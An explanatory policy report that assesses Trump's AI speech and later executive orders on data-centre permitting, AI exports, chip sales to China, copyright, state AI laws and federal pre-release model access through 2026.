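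The order sets no target for how many projects agencies should approve or how quickly, so its success is hard to measure. Agencies have made progress on some parts of it. By the time of the speech, the Energy Department had already chosen four of its own sites for data centres and power plants: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. In January 2026 the Army Corps of Engineers reissued its nationwide permits and named data centres among the commercial developments covered by one of them. That permit still applies only to projects that destroy no more than half an acre of wetlands and other waters, a low limit for a large campus.

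Trump claimed much more on 23 July 2026, a year after the speech, when he said that Lee Zeldin was finishing in two to four weeks what used to take "years and years", according to a transcript from Senate Democrats (2026). He was also talking about factories and other plants, so the claim is weak evidence about this order even if he was right.

Spending on data centres has grown. In the speech, Trump said that Meta, Amazon, Google and Microsoft were investing at least $320 billion in 2025. Kratsios (2026) said in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* that the four largest US AI companies planned to spend nearly $700 billion in 2026. But the companies had committed the 2025 money before Trump signed the orders, and rising demand for AI explains the growth at least as well as faster permits do.

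Many of the remaining obstacles are outside federal permitting. A data centre on private land may need few or no federal permits, but it needs a grid connection from a utility and usually zoning approval from a county or town. Trump can order the Environmental Protection Agency to speed up permitting, but he has no such authority over county planning boards. DWT also noted that the order doesn't address where data centres will get their water.

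Trump wanted companies to address the grid problem by building their own power plants. He said a company that did so would become its own utility and could sell its spare electricity back to the grid. Order 14318 does not give companies the right to sell electricity. It counts a gas or nuclear plant built for a data centre as a component, so the plant can get faster federal permits, but the states largely decide who may sell electricity and on what terms. A company would also need a grid connection to sell its surplus, although the plant was meant to let it operate without one.

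Trump returned to the idea at a meeting on 4 March 2026 about protecting electricity customers, where he said people had thought he was kidding, according to another transcript from Senate Democrats (2026). By July he was saying that companies would fund all of their own electricity needs. Equipment shortages may be the harder limit. Taylor and Reolfi (2026), in *An Inflection Point for the U.S. Power Sector*, found that developers were planning many more gas plants and had cancelled only 1.5 GW of the 51.6 GW of fossil capacity planned at the start of 2025. But they warned that gas turbines are scarce and that nobody knows how much of the predicted data-centre demand will arrive.

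Local opposition has become a serious obstacle to data centres. In November 2026, voters sided against them in nearly all of the 41 local ballot measures that CNBC counted. Trump has suggested that China is behind the resistance. In a clip transcribed in Grabien's *Trump*, he says that "a lot of people" think China is spending heavily to promote the message "Don't build". Foreign money could pay for some advertising, but residents have their own reasons to object, including water use and electricity bills. Trump seems to accept the concern about bills, since he has spent much of 2026 promising that the companies, not their neighbours, will pay for the power.

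### Selling the full stack

Trump said his second order would turn America into "an AI export powerhouse" and give companies "the freedom to do what you want to do". The White House's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), the text of Executive Order 14320, creates the American AI Exports Program, through which the government can help sell and finance AI systems abroad. Proposals must comply with every existing export control, so the order gives companies no new freedom to export.

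Under the program, a group of companies offers a foreign market a "full-stack" package with five parts:

- hardware such as chips and servers, with data-centre storage, cloud services and networking;
- systems for moving and labelling data;
- AI models;
- measures to keep the models and systems secure;
- applications for a particular use, such as healthcare or farming.

A consortium might propose an AI system for hospitals in Indonesia. It would have to explain who would build, own and operate the data centres, how much of the hardware was made in the US, and what federal help it wanted. The secretary of commerce would decide whether to accept the proposal, after consulting three other departments and the White House science office. If he did, the project would become a "priority AI export package", with priority access to the government's existing tools for financing exports. These include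 direct loans, loan guarantees, equity investments, feasibility studies and political risk insurance, which pays out if, say, a foreign government seizes the data centre. The consortium would still need an export licence for any chip that requires one.

The order requires every proposal to include all five parts of the package. That might suit a country with no AI industry of its own, but it would be less attractive to one that already has data centres and wants only the chips, or that would rather train its own models than rent American ones. The order doesn't restrict buyers to friendly countries, although the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes the Export of American AI Technologies* (2025) describes the packages as being for "allies and partners worldwide". In practice, most of the restrictions on who can buy come from export controls.

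The Commerce Department had 90 days, until 21 October 2025, to establish and implement the program. It launched the program that day by asking the public how it should work. The order set no date for the call for proposals and gave consortia up to 90 days to respond once it came out, so the department could meet its deadline without receiving any proposals.

Two weeks after the speech, the science adviser promoted the stack to Asian and Pacific ministers as "a powerful tool for bilateral diplomacy" (Kratsios, 2025, *Remarks by Director Kratsios at the APEC Digital and AI Ministerial Meeting*). Trump had also shown that he could make large deals without the program when he signed an AI agreement with the United Arab Emirates during his trip to the Gulf in May, two months before the order.

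### The diffusion rule

In the speech, Trump said that "upon taking office" he had repealed Biden's diffusion rule, which had "crippled" American AI exports. Biden's officials issued the rule in January 2025, a week before they left office. It sorted countries into three tiers. Close allies could buy advanced chips with few limits, most other countries faced caps, and China and other adversaries remained largely cut off. The rule was meant to stop China from getting or using chips through third countries.

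Trump's administration announced the repeal on 13 May 2025, almost four months after he took office and two days before companies would have had to start complying with most of the rule. Its main limits never applied, so the rule Trump blamed can't have crippled exports. Some buyers may have changed their plans in anticipation of it, and earlier Biden rules had already slowed chip sales to the Gulf.

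His objection to the tiers is stronger. Biden put India in the middle tier, along with Israel and Poland, and governments that consider themselves American partners disliked being ranked below others. In New Delhi in February 2026, Kratsios told his hosts that Trump had ended a system that placed them "in a supposed second tier".

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) accepted part of this criticism but still argued for a system of tiers. It recommended better treatment for India, Israel and Poland, a tougher effort against smuggling to China, and using access to chips as leverage in negotiations. This seems a sensible middle position, because a government can treat Poland as an ally and still ask where a shipment of chips ended up.

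### Selling chips to China

Nine days before the speech, Nvidia announced that the US government would let it resume selling the H20 to China, a chip designed to stay within earlier export limits. The Trump administration had blocked those sales in April. In August Trump agreed to grant the licences in return for 15% of the revenue, but the Chinese government then discouraged its companies from buying the chip.

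He went further on 8 December 2025, when he said that Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the H200, a much more powerful chip, if the government got 25%. The speaker at the Council on Foreign Relations briefing called this a "very significant" reversal. Biden's policy had been to keep as large a lead over China as possible, mainly through chips. The same day, the Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network accused of smuggling, or trying to smuggle, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips to China and elsewhere.

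The case for exporting freely is that countries the US refuses to supply will buy AI from Chinese suppliers such as Huawei instead. They will then build their data centres and train their engineers around Chinese equipment, and be difficult to win back. Export sales also pay for research into the next generation of American chips. Trump made this case briefly in the speech when he warned against forcing America's partners "into rival technology".

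Opponents of selling the H200 to China argue that advanced AI takes very large numbers of chips, and that China can't yet make enough good ones. Each shipment that reaches a Chinese developer, licensed or smuggled, eases the shortage that most constrains it. On this view, the sales give up part of the US lead in exchange for revenue.

Both arguments can be right, because they are mostly about different buyers. The first is persuasive for India or the Emirates, provided that someone checks where the chips go. The Action Plan recommended exploring ways to verify the location of advanced chips, which would help. The first argument is much weaker for China, because China is America's rival, not a partner that might turn to one. Defenders of the sales reply that Chinese developers who depend on Nvidia will be slower to adopt Huawei's chips. But the Chinese government's response to the H20 suggests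 that it is determined to end that dependence whatever Washington sells. In that case Chinese companies can use American chips to keep up while their own suppliers improve.

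## Copyright, state laws and federal rules: what Trump asked for without an order

Trump also cited China when he argued that AI developers should be allowed to learn from copyrighted work without paying for each item. He could not make that change, or set the single federal standard he called for, by himself. An executive order can't rewrite the Copyright Act, and it can't override state laws unless a federal statute gives the president that power.

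### The reader who owes nothing

Trump compared AI to a person reading a book, who gains "great knowledge" without breaking copyright law or having to "make deals with every content provider". He wanted AI to be free to use "that pool of knowledge" in the same way. He said paying for each work was "not doable" because it would take thousands of contract negotiations, and that China was "not doing it". He kept one restriction, that "you can't copy or plagiarize an article" (Institute for Policy Innovation, *President Trump's Comments on Copyright & AI (excerpt)*).

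The comparison with a reader is partly right. Copyright doesn't protect facts or ideas, so nobody owes an author for learning from a book. But the law does restrict copying, and a developer, unlike a reader, has to make copies to download the text, store it and run it through the model during training. Taken literally, Trump's ban on copying would forbid the training he wanted to allow. He presumably meant that a model must not reproduce an article in its answers. Also, somebody has normally paid for a reader's book, even if it was a library, whereas some developers took their books from pirate sites.

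Whether a developer may make those copies without permission or payment depends on fair use, the doctrine that allows some such uses of protected works. Judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it was used, and the effect on the market for the original. The factors do not include what Chinese companies pay. Chinese rules in force since 2023 require developers to respect intellectual property in their training data, although Trump may well be right that few of them pay.

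His argument about the number of negotiations was stronger, because no company could sign a contract with the writer of every web page. But developers can still pay some of them. Some media companies had already made deals with AI companies for the use of their reporting, as eWeek noted in its article on the remark. Radio stations have long solved a similar problem by buying blanket licences from organisations that represent many songwriters at once.

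The Action Plan doesn't deal with copyright. Officials said copyright was a matter for the courts, according to the Politico report *Trump derides copyright and state rules in AI Action Plan launch*, which Currier (2025) quoted on an ethics blog.

### Two rulings in June 2025

The law was unsettled when Trump spoke. In May 2025 the US Copyright Office, which advises Congress, published a draft report concluding that only some AI training is fair use. The office thought non-commercial research was likely to qualify. It thought the hardest use to defend was training on vast numbers of protected works, especially pirated ones, to make commercial products that compete with those works. Trump dismissed the head of the office, Shira Perlmutter, the day after the draft was published. She sued, and an appeals court let her return to work that September while the case continued.

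In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued Anthropic for training its models on their books. Judge William Alsup ruled on 23 June 2025 that the training was fair use, because Anthropic had used the books to make something very different from them. He also allowed the company to scan print books it had bought. But he held that fair use did not cover the more than seven million pirated books Anthropic had downloaded and kept in a permanent library.

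Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta on much narrower grounds. The thirteen authors who sued had not produced good evidence that Meta's models harmed the market for their books. Chhabria wrote that authors with better evidence would often win, since a model can flood the market with competing works.

The judges disagreed about almost the same comparison that Trump would make a month later. Alsup likened the authors' complaint to objecting that teaching schoolchildren to write well creates competitors. Chhabria rejected this because a child who learns to write can't produce countless competing books at almost no cost. He also reasoned that if companies need the books as badly as they say, they will find a way to pay for them, which Trump would call "not doable".

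### Authors, companies and a $1.5 billion settlement

Authors and artists protested against Trump's remark. The Publishers Weekly headline *Trump's AI Action Plan Would Nuke Copyright Law* (2025) reflected the book trade's alarm, though it describes his remark more accurately than the plan. AI companies had already asked for much the same thing. OpenAI told the government in March 2025 that the race would be "effectively over" if Chinese developers had free access to data and American ones did not, and Google also wanted developers to be able to train on public material. More than 400 people in film and music signed a letter opposing those requests. Two days before the speech, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would let people sue companies for training on their work without consent.

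In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the *Bartz* case over its pirated library, or about $3,000 for each of roughly half a million books. The settlement covered past piracy and gave Anthropic no right to train on other books, so it doesn't establish a market price for training rights. It does make it harder to believe that the industry can't afford to pay, since the whole sum is about 0.2% of what the four largest US AI companies planned to spend in 2026.

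The administration's formal position became more cautious than the speech. Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Executive Order on establishing the National Policy Framework* notes that Trump's December 2025 order on state laws listed "respect for copyrights" as an aim of a national standard. In March 2026 the White House told Congress that it believed training on copyrighted works was lawful, but it acknowledged the opposing arguments and asked Congress to leave the question to the courts. It also suggested that Congress consider letting copyright owners negotiate with AI companies as a group, which would avoid most of the separate negotiations Trump complained about. The Supreme Court has not ruled on whether training is fair use, so a developer's safest course in late 2026 is still to buy or license its copies.

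### Why the strictest state would rule

Trump argued that without a single standard, one state could control the whole industry. According to Roll Call's transcript, he said that under 50 sets of laws "the most restrictive state of all will be the one that rules", and that a governor who disliked AI could put a company out of business. He cited California's car emissions rules, which he had just ended and which he said had added thousands of dollars to the price of a car.

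Trump was right that some strict state laws can affect the whole country. A company trains its best model once, at great cost, and can't train another for each state. If California requires safety tests during development, users in Texas get the tested model too. The argument is much weaker for laws about how people use AI, because a company can show a notice only to users in Illinois, or audit a hiring tool only for employers there. A strict state rule that spreads may also be a good one. Trump warned in the same passage about having to cater to "the toughest country", but a federal standard would not help with strict laws abroad.

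Someone had warned Trump that the idea was unpopular, and a recent Senate vote supported the warning. The House had passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws as part of a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order on National AI Policy Framework* (2025). The vote was on 1 July 2025, three weeks before the speech. The margin overstates the opposition, because a compromise had just collapsed and even Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main champion in the Senate, voted to remove it once it was certain to fail.

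The Action Plan was milder. It called on federal agencies not to fund states with burdensome AI rules, according to PBS News' *Trump reveals AI action plan shaped by his tech supporters*.

### Order 14365

Trump returned to the subject in November 2025, writing in a post, "We MUST have one Federal Standard" (quoted in Fox News' *Trump aims to reshape global economy with historic new tariffs*). Republican leaders tried and failed to add a moratorium to the annual defence bill. On 11 December Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). He said at the signing that companies could not get "50 different approvals from 50 different states", according to Wichita Liberty's *Trump Signs Executive Order Centralizing AI Regulation Under Federal Control*. This was an exaggeration, since the main state laws required disclosure,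 testing or reporting rather than approval.

The order told the attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for any money from BEAD, the federal broadband programme, that remains after they have paid for building their networks. The order does not itself invalidate any state law, according to *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape* by the law firm Baker Botts.

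Attorney General Pam Bondi set up the task force on 9 January 2026. The funding threat depends on a list of onerous laws, which the Commerce Department had until 11 March to publish. The department had not published it by late April, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*.

Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil-liberties group, wrote that the president "does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws" (Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026)). He is right that the order alone cannot eliminate them. Trump's officials seem to have accepted this, since they relied on lawsuits, federal money and a request to Congress.

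### Colorado gives way before a ruling

The first court fight was over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which required companies to guard against "algorithmic discrimination" in decisions such as hiring. Elon Musk's company xAI sued on 9 April 2026, and the Justice Department asked to join the case on 24 April. The department's lawyers argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection because it forced companies to prevent even unintended differences in outcome by race or sex, while exempting some discrimination meant to advance diversity. The department's move appears to have been the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law*.

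Three days later the court granted a joint request to pause enforcement, as the compliance company Secure Privacy noted. On 14 May, before any judge had ruled on the constitutional argument, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notices. EPIC complained that the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements", so the administration got much of what it wanted. But Colorado's legislators had postponed the act once and tried to rewrite it before anyone sued, so the lawsuit probably sped up their retreat rather than causing it.

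The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, then tried another approach. On 1 July it voted 2–0 to seek comments on a statement that a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. Courts sometimes set aside a state law that conflicts with a federal one, even if Congress never mentioned preemption. But Congress has passed no general AI law that Colorado's could conflict with, so the FTC would have to rely on its broad powers over unfair and deceptive business practices. EPIC told the commission that it had no authority to preempt state law.

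### The states' reply

States have mostly kept trying to regulate AI. Legislators introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, and some of the sponsors were Republicans, according to a policy specialist in ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). Many of the bills are narrower than earlier ones, covering chatbots for children or AI that employers use. Mary Edly-Allen, who sponsored an Illinois bill that passed almost unanimously, answered Trump's threat by saying "we're pretty independent". Her bill would require developers of the largest models to have protocols against catastrophes such as a biological attack, and to hire an independent auditor to check that they follow their own policies.

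The White House promised not to target state laws that prevent fraud or protect consumers and children, but it could still target laws like the Illinois one. The states reasonably reply that Congress has not passed anything to replace these laws, so a moratorium without a federal standard would only remove rules.

### What Congress might do

The White House sent Congress its recommendations on 20 March 2026 and asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard" that would override conflicting state laws. EPIC called the document "light on protection". The leading bill comes from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Their June draft would have preempted state laws for three years, and a safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)).

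Their bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers regarding transparency about risks, outside audits and incident reports. States could still regulate companies that use AI, protect minors and set terms for their own purchases.

On 19 November Trahan called for "floor preemption", according to Broadband Breakfast, meaning that federal law would override only state laws that protect people less than it does. This is nearly the opposite of what Trump asked for, because the strictest state would still set the standard. If Illinois required stricter audits than Congress did, for example, a developer would still have to meet the Illinois requirement.

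Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January, which improves the prospects of a floor. But Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, points out that any bill has to survive a presidential veto. Londono, who writes for the libertarian Cato Institute, hopes for light regulation that both sides can accept. Smith (2026) and two co-authors, in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expect the patchwork of state laws to continue but think the elections could bring a federal standard. Trump has some reason to compromise, because the states will keep legislating if he vetoes everything.

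### "Smart" rules from Washington

Trump said in the speech that he wanted federal rules if they were "smart". In June 2026 he signed an order calling for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top AI models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly states that it creates no licensing requirement. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the June order as part of the same effort as the order on state laws.

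In practice, the government was more forceful. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally govern what leaves the country, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which the company restored on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as de facto licensing. That seems fair, because a developer that has seen a rival withdraw its best models for 19 days is unlikely to treat a voluntary request as optional.

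Early access could help officials find a dangerous capability, such as skill at hacking, before the public gets the model. But Trump had complained in the speech that one hostile governor could hold up a company, and now one federal department has held one up. It is also hard to tell how smart the rules are, because in early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

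Trump's statements that autumn varied. On 14 September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026). Three weeks later he announced a "Super Intelligence Force", a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they didn't leave the US far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

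The November statements are compatible if Trump means light or voluntary guardrails. They are harder to reconcile with his Commerce Department's June order that Anthropic take a product off the market, since few regulations are stricter than that.
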